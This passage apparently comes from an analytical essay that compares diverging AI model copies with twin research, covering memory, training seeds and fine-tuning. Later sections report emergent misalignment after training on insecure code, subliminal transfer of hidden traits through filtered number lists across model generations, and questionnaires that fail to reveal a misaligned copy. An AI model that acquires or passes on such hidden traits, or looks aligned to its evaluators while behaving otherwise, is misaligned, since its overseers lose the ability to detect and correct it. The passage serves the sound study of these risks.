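Most of these results depend on models' descriptions of themselves, which there are good reasons to distrust. Psychologists developed the personality tests for people, and the questions may have appeared in the models' training text. Some models answer almost at random. When Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-4.7-Flash the same questions twice with nothing in between, its total score changed by 4.85, compared with the 5.67 expected from random answers. The tests also measure personality rather than priorities, so a model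 that describes itself as more outgoing may still weigh honesty against profit exactly as before.

A more serious problem is that the self-descriptions hardly predict choices. Wang and colleagues had their personas make ten decisions in everyday scenarios before and after each life event, then compared the changes in their decisions with the changes in their test scores. The correlations in eight models ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. When both measures changed, they moved in the same direction between 48% and 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

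Measurement noise could explain some of the weak correlation between changes in self-description and changes in decisions. The correlation was highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.105. Its changes in test scores just after an event correlated at 0.67 with those measured a little later. If the decisions were equally reliable, removing the noise would raise 0.105 only to about 0.16. Knowing how a persona's self-description had changed would still tell an experimenter very little about how its decisions had changed.

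Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position, and had another model judge which one. After a debate, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 24.9%, but their actions had shifted almost equally, by 40.6% and 40.0%. A ranking of models by how easily their views change would therefore depend on whether it measured stated beliefs or actions.

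Self-reports still have some value. In Smolin and Wilder's tests of factual beliefs, a single probability stated by one of the best models had over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the model's other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less predictive. Unlike a question about how sociable one is, a question about how likely a patient is to be ill is clearly linked to a particular decision, whether to test for the illness.

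Measures that force a trade-off should give better evidence about values. Dividing 100 points among five uses for a grant is one such measure, as are the Rokeach rankings in the twin studies. The copies diverged most clearly on the points task, but only on the subject they had discussed for 30 rounds. These studies did not test whether the two groups would also split a different budget differently, which would be much better evidence that they had acquired different priorities.

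### What memory carries forward

An owner can erase all these differences by resetting the copies. The experiments show less about how long the differences last without a reset. Zheng and colleagues tested their agents immediately after the last round, so it is unknown whether the changes would have outlasted the conversation. Wang and colleagues repeated the personality test after three turns of unrelated dialogue. Between 63% and 85% of the larger changes were still in the same direction, but the life event was still in the context. To stay different for months, a copy generally needs a stored memory that it rereads in later sessions.

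In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's memories influence it. They placed 50 agents in a simulated world with three social platforms and gave them no task. All the agents ran on the same model, but each had its own fixed character description and wrote its own memories. In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian character, whose answers to a large set of personality measures were far outside the range of the others' answers.

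The researchers then copied the authoritarian agent's memory into ordinary agents, which kept their own character descriptions. Across twenty pairs, the recipients moved about 60% of the way towards the donor on the personality measures. Giving ordinary agents the authoritarian character description without changing their memories had a slightly smaller effect.

The effects of the memory and the description must overlap, because they add up to about 120%, while an agent given both would be a duplicate of the donor and so move exactly 100%. They probably overlap because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memories, which therefore already contained much of its character. Giving an authoritarian agent an ordinary agent's memory only partly undoes that character, moving it back by about 40% and leaving it about 60% of the way from ordinary to authoritarian.

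Some of the evidence comes from behaviour as well as personality tests. Researchers swapped two agents' memories and current conversations, then restarted the world. From its next turn, each agent acted like the other, despite keeping its own character description. This is close to the predicted result for copies with frozen weights.

The 60% figure may not apply to ordinary copies. All twenty tests used one model, one world and the same donor, which was about 14 standard deviations from the rest of the population. Two copies of a customer-service assistant that had spent a year dealing with different customers would have far less dramatic memories to exchange.

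The same study contains evidence that different histories need not lead to very different outcomes. Alisch and colleagues ran the world ten times from the same starting point, which gave them ten copies of every agent with separate histories. Of 37 measures of the society and its agents' behaviour, 32 were stable across the ten worlds. Pairs of agents that formed a lasting tie in at least five worlds were 2.7 times as common as the agents' sociability would predict. In this setting, the starting characters shaped the agents' relationships even though each world unfolded differently. But stable relationships do not prove stable values, and the researchers found these recurring pairs in only one combination of model and character descriptions.

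How an agent records its history may also matter. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their agents' structured notes with verbatim excerpts from conversations, the average change in Greenfield rose from 1.68 to 2.48. They had only three such runs per scenario, too few for a significant result, but summaries could plausibly discard some of what makes copies diverge.

Stored memory can also defeat an attempt to restore a copy. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive. The agent then built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam restored the original description, left the memories in place and had another model score the agent's answers to five risky tasks, such as whether to approve a contract. The score for decisiveness had been 2.0 at the start and 7.0 after the change,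 and it came back only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

With only five tasks and one AI judge, the exact figure means little. The experiment also can't show that the earlier description of the agent had a lasting effect. The agent may have kept giving quick answers because its notes recorded that users liked them. An agent with the original description and the same users might have built up similar notes and become just as decisive. Either way, two copies with identical weights and instructions would behave differently if only one of them had those notes.

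An owner can remove most of the differences between copies by giving them all one shared memory. But once a developer trains two copies on different material, neither a shared memory nor a full reset is enough to make them alike again.

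## Experiments on AI models trained further from a shared starting point

Two models that start alike can differ after further training because their training examples had different content or because of chance, such as the order of the examples. Researchers can isolate the effect of chance by training one design on the same text many times and changing only the training seed.

### The same text with different seeds

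Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, ran such an experiment with 278 small models. Their analysis is the closest AI research has come to the way twin researchers split variance. Each model learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities by code and never gave their coordinates, so each model had to build its own internal map. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed the two regions, so a model could do well only if its map placed them correctly relative to each other.

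After pretraining, the models predicted the training text almost equally well, with loss, the usual measure of prediction error, varying within a band of 5%. Their accuracy on the mixed test, however, ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. The researchers count anything up to 0.205 as failure, and 216 of the 278 models failed. Only 15 reached 0.30. Low loss was a poor predictor of accuracy on this test, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among those 15, about as many as a random pick of 27 would include.

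To compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers took seven pretrained models and fine-tuned each one 14 times, changing only the order of the examples. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. They had picked the seven to cover the range from worst to best, which inflates that figure. When they repeated the experiment with 43 models picked at random, fine-tuning each one ten times, the share was 73.6%.

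Recomputing these percentages from the published test statistics shows that they are the same quantity as repeatability in the clonal fish, so 0.736 is also the correlation between two fine-tunings of one pretrained model. By the square-root rule, two such models are 51% as far apart as two models from separate pretraining runs. We would expect this if chance events early in training matter most, as chance events during growth seem to in animals.

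But the task was synthetic, and the score measures an ability, such as relating Lima to Lagos, so a difference in scores doesn't show that models have different priorities.

A seed also does not act like a gene with an effect of its own. It sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text. To separate the two, Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten models with the text orders of the same ten and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A model's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other text orders (correlation −0.12) nor how well its text order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best model's starting weights averaged only 0.15 with other orders. Its success came from one particular combination, so a developer could not reproduce it by keeping the starting weights and changing the order.

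The range seems to be smaller than seven-fold in ordinary language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia, a language model with 410 million weights, that differed only in pretraining seed. The models' accuracy on questions that required combining two separately learned facts ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, had trained nine of those versions and nine at each of four smaller sizes. With the original Pythia models, that made ten at each of five sizes. Models of one size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and only two of the 50 stood out. They agreed less on individual answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a question with four equally likely options, that would mean giving the same answer 62.5% of the time.

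Agreement between the models had reached about 0.7 after 1,000 steps of training. It fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Identical twins' values seem to follow a similar pattern, moving apart early and then diverging no further. The models' early agreement may be superficial, though, because at that stage they have only just begun to give answers that are better than random, and they rely heavily on how common each word is, which is the same for all of them.

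Gender bias is the closest thing to a value that this study measured. It varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to unreliable tests, so it is weak evidence about whether the models had different attitudes. Refusals provide better evidence. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from one pretraining run refused nearly the same requests when they differed only in the order of later training examples (correlation 0.984). The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data.

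### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Adoption studies test whether children more closely resemble their biological parents or their adoptive parents. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar design with AI models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the fine-tuning dataset that developers had used for each. They then fine-tuned both models on both datasets, with three random seeds for each pairing.

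They then measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Each model got a score between −1 and 1 for every bias. On two of the biases, the developers' own fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 had scores of opposite sign. For example, on a test of whether prior beliefs sway judgements about logical arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the exchange, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores on these two biases and most built on T5 still had positive ones, so these biases depended more on the starting model than on the later training.

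Across all 32 biases, the average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 if they came from the same pretrained model and 1.33 if they did not, so models with the same origin were 89% as far apart as models with different origins. Models that shared only their fine-tuning data were 96% as far apart as models that didn't share it. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their figures support the view that pretraining has more influence than fine-tuning data, but models with the same origin resembled each other only weakly, about as much as fraternal twins do in their values.

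Noise probably lowers the measured resemblance. The researchers averaged the scores of their three seeds and compared them with the scores of the developers' versions, which were trained on the same kind of data. The correlations were only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The design favours origin over upbringing in two ways. First, OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment is closer to an adoption between species than between families. Models that differed only in their pretraining seed would have far fewer inherited differences. Second, the fine-tuning was light. The researchers cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

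Itzhak and colleagues partly answer the second objection by testing models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The biases of these models also grouped by pretrained model. But biases are habits of judgement, and the result may not hold for priorities, which developers often try to change during fine-tuning.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some fine-tuning data changes a model far more than other data does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this effect in two models from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, with secure code as a control.

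Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated how well the answers fitted the behaviour that developers want, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

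Two models that both started as GPT-4.1 ended up 52 points apart after a single pass through their training examples. Fine-tuning on secure code barely changed GPT-4.1's rating, so the gap came from the content of the examples rather than from retraining itself. The researchers trained each model only once on each kind of code, so chance may have affected the results, but the random seed is unlikely to explain why ratings fell in all four models.

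Part of the fall in the Alibaba models' ratings looks like general damage. After training on harmless code, Qwen3's rating fell by 11 points and the separate coherence rating of its answers fell from 98.8 to 45.6, which is lower than after training on insecure code. After Qwen3.5 was trained on insecure code, GPT-4o could rate only 140 of its 240 answers. The result for GPT-4o is the clearest, because its answers stayed coherent (95.8) while its rating fell by 25 points.

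It is harder to say whether a model's values have changed. The breadth of the effect suggests that they have, because bad behavior on unrelated subjects reflects a change in more than one opinion. But GPT-4.1 did not behave badly all the time. Costa and Vicente's standard errors imply that the ratings of its answers had a standard deviation of about 5 points before fine-tuning and about 40 after fine-tuning on insecure code. With an average of 42, the largest possible standard deviation is 49, so the answers must have been mostly either acceptable or very bad. If the model had acquired a lasting priority, its choices should have been more consistent.

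Answers to a moral questionnaire also became less stable after fine-tuning on insecure code. Costa and Vicente asked each model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and to answer 30 questions based on Moral Foundations Theory ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

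Most models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly every moral concern, including care and fairness, when they answered as themselves. The original models rated care and fairness low when the researchers told them to play a toxic character. A developer relying on this questionnaire could conclude that a misaligned copy cared about others as much as before.

There are two main explanations for the effect. One is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on insecure code moves it towards a malicious one. Costa and Vicente propose that the fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. In Qwen3, they found that differences between characters took up fewer dimensions in the model's internal activity after this fine-tuning, most clearly in its last layers. A copy that has only switched character still has the same range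 of characters as the other copies, and further training might bring the original back. If the copy has lost the distinctions between characters, the developer would have to rebuild them.

### Ordinary reading

Most text a developer might use for further training is neither harmful nor meant to change a model's character. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining one model, Llama-3-8B, on 11 mixtures of text. One version was trained on court documents, another on classic literature and a third on medical research alongside Wikipedia. Each received about 68.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and was then given a personality test of 1,000 questions with scores from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that the text a model is trained on gives it a stable personality.

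The largest change was in extraversion, which fell from 3.33 to 2.91 in two of the versions. It fell in all 11 versions, by 0.30 on average, whatever text they were trained on. The versions differed from one another much less, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so most of the change in this trait was shared.

Even the small differences between versions may be noise. If the questions are split evenly among the five traits, each score is an average of 200 answers. A model that answered at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from one test to the next. The standard deviation of scores across the 11 versions ranged from 0.09 for agreeableness to 0.15 for openness and conscientiousness. The original model's answers were also nearly as scattered as random ones. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that training on different texts made the models diverge, and better evidence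 that further training on any text moved them all slightly.

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, much less text had a much larger effect. Each set of bad medical, financial or sports advice, which Costa and Vicente also used, contains only 6,000 to 7,000 examples. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount.

### Traits that pass between models with a shared origin

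Training can also make copies more alike, even in traits the training text doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In their main experiments, a "teacher" model with a trait such as a fondness for owls writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove any list that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student comes to like owls too. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the trait passed in those experiments only if teacher and student came from the same base model or already behaved alike.

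Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned. Intuitively, the same weights produce both the numbers and the liking for owls, so adjusting them to match the teacher's numbers also moves them, on the whole, towards the teacher in other respects. In a student that started from different weights, the adjustments that reproduce the numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

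Yang and Park's results fit this account. When they trained a poor model to imitate the outputs of a good one from a different seed, the outputs became more alike, but the poor model's accuracy on the mixed test stayed at 0.07. When they instead made its internal map match the good model's, its accuracy rose to about 0.28.

Subliminal learning gives copies a way to converge that twins lack. Twins can imitate only what they see or hear of each other, but a copy trained on another copy's spreadsheets might pick up preferences that don't appear in them. If a company retrains one copy and then uses its output to train the others, the others may drift towards it. The copies would then become more alike while all moving away from their original values.

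Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Vo and colleagues cite one study in which the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning and another that found it reliably only with low-rank fine-tuning. They also cite evidence that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models with different architectures. A shared origin may therefore make transfer easier without always being necessary.

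Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait survives when passed down a chain of models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl as an answer, then had each copy write 30,000 lists of numbers. They kept only lists made of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and had that copy write the numbers for the next. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains. At each generation they asked the model to choose an animal, wording the question 20 different ways.

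The teachers named the owl every time, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The first generation named it 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. From the second generation on, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate. This share rose from 86% in the early generations to 93% in the later ones, so the decline slowed. The data are not enough to determine whether the preference would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

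These figures probably overstate how well a typical trait survives. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced many usable lists. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in their seed. All eight always named the owl, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher had answered mostly in words, and too few lists remained to pass the preference on. A preference for owls is also a taste, which is very different from a priority that guides many choices.

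The researchers had trained every model in the chains with the same default instructions in its context. When they removed those instructions, the tenth-generation models never named an owl. But their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers' on all 20 questions. Adding that shift to the original model, again without the default instructions, made it name owls in about 19% of its answers. Two copies can therefore give the same answers in one context but still have a difference in their weights that shows up in another.

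### Chance and content compared with twins

The table gives the differences between models on the scale used for twins, where 100% is the difference between individuals who do not share what is listed in the first column.

| What the pair shares | What researchers measured | Gap between the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and fine-tuning data (Yang and Park) | Accuracy on a new task | 51% |
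| Pretrained model (Itzhak and colleagues) | Cognitive biases | 89% |
| Fine-tuning data (Itzhak and colleagues) | Cognitive biases | 96% |
| Genes and home (identical twins in three studies) | Values | 72% to 82% |

The percentages all depend on comparisons with strangers, but the studies define strangers differently. In Yang and Park's study, a stranger is a model trained on the same text with a different seed. In the cross-tuning study, it is a model with a different architecture and different training text, and for twins it is an unrelated person from the same population. If Yang and Park had included models from other companies, the gap between strangers would probably have been wider and the 51% smaller.

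Nobody can predict the direction of chance effects in training, and the same is true of the nonshared influences on twins. Yang and Park found no measure of a pretrained model that reliably predicted which seeds would do well. Plomin and others had the same difficulty predicting outcomes from twins' experiences. A developer who trains a thousand models that differ only in their seeds can expect them to vary around an average that hardly changes.

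The content of the training examples is different, because a developer knows which examples each model saw and can shift the average on purpose. In an equal mix of answers from the GPT-4.1 trained on secure code and the one trained on insecure code, the type of code accounts for about 44% of the variance in the ratings of single answers, calculated from the published standard errors. Measured differences in twins' experiences typically account for 1% or 2% of the variance. Part of this gap comes from the study design, because Costa and Vicente chose two sharply opposed sets of examples, while most twins have fairly similar lives, and a wider range of experiences explains more of the variance. But no experience that twin researchers have measured changes people's behaviour on unrelated subjects as reliably as the insecure code changed the models' behaviour.

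It also matters whether later training undoes earlier training. Differences between identical twins' personalities may fade over the years, and Byrnes's account predicts that minds with the same inner reward should become alike again. Yang and Park came closest to testing this in models. In one variant of their experiment, they removed every statement that linked a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and the models formed two unconnected maps. Fine-tuning those models on the missing statements did not make up for their absence from pretraining. Accuracy on the mixed test remained at 0.11, and none of 25 runs scored above 0.205. About 22% of models that had seen the links from the start scored above that level. If the fine-tuned models had the same success rate and the runs were independent, the chance of no success in 25 would be about one in 500.

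That result concerns geometry, and values may be easier to change back. The test suggested for the reward account trains copies differently and then trains them all in the same way. Its first stage could train some copies on insecure code and others on secure code. Testing the copies' choices after every few hundred examples would also show how quickly they diverge, which can't be measured by testing only before and after fine-tuning.
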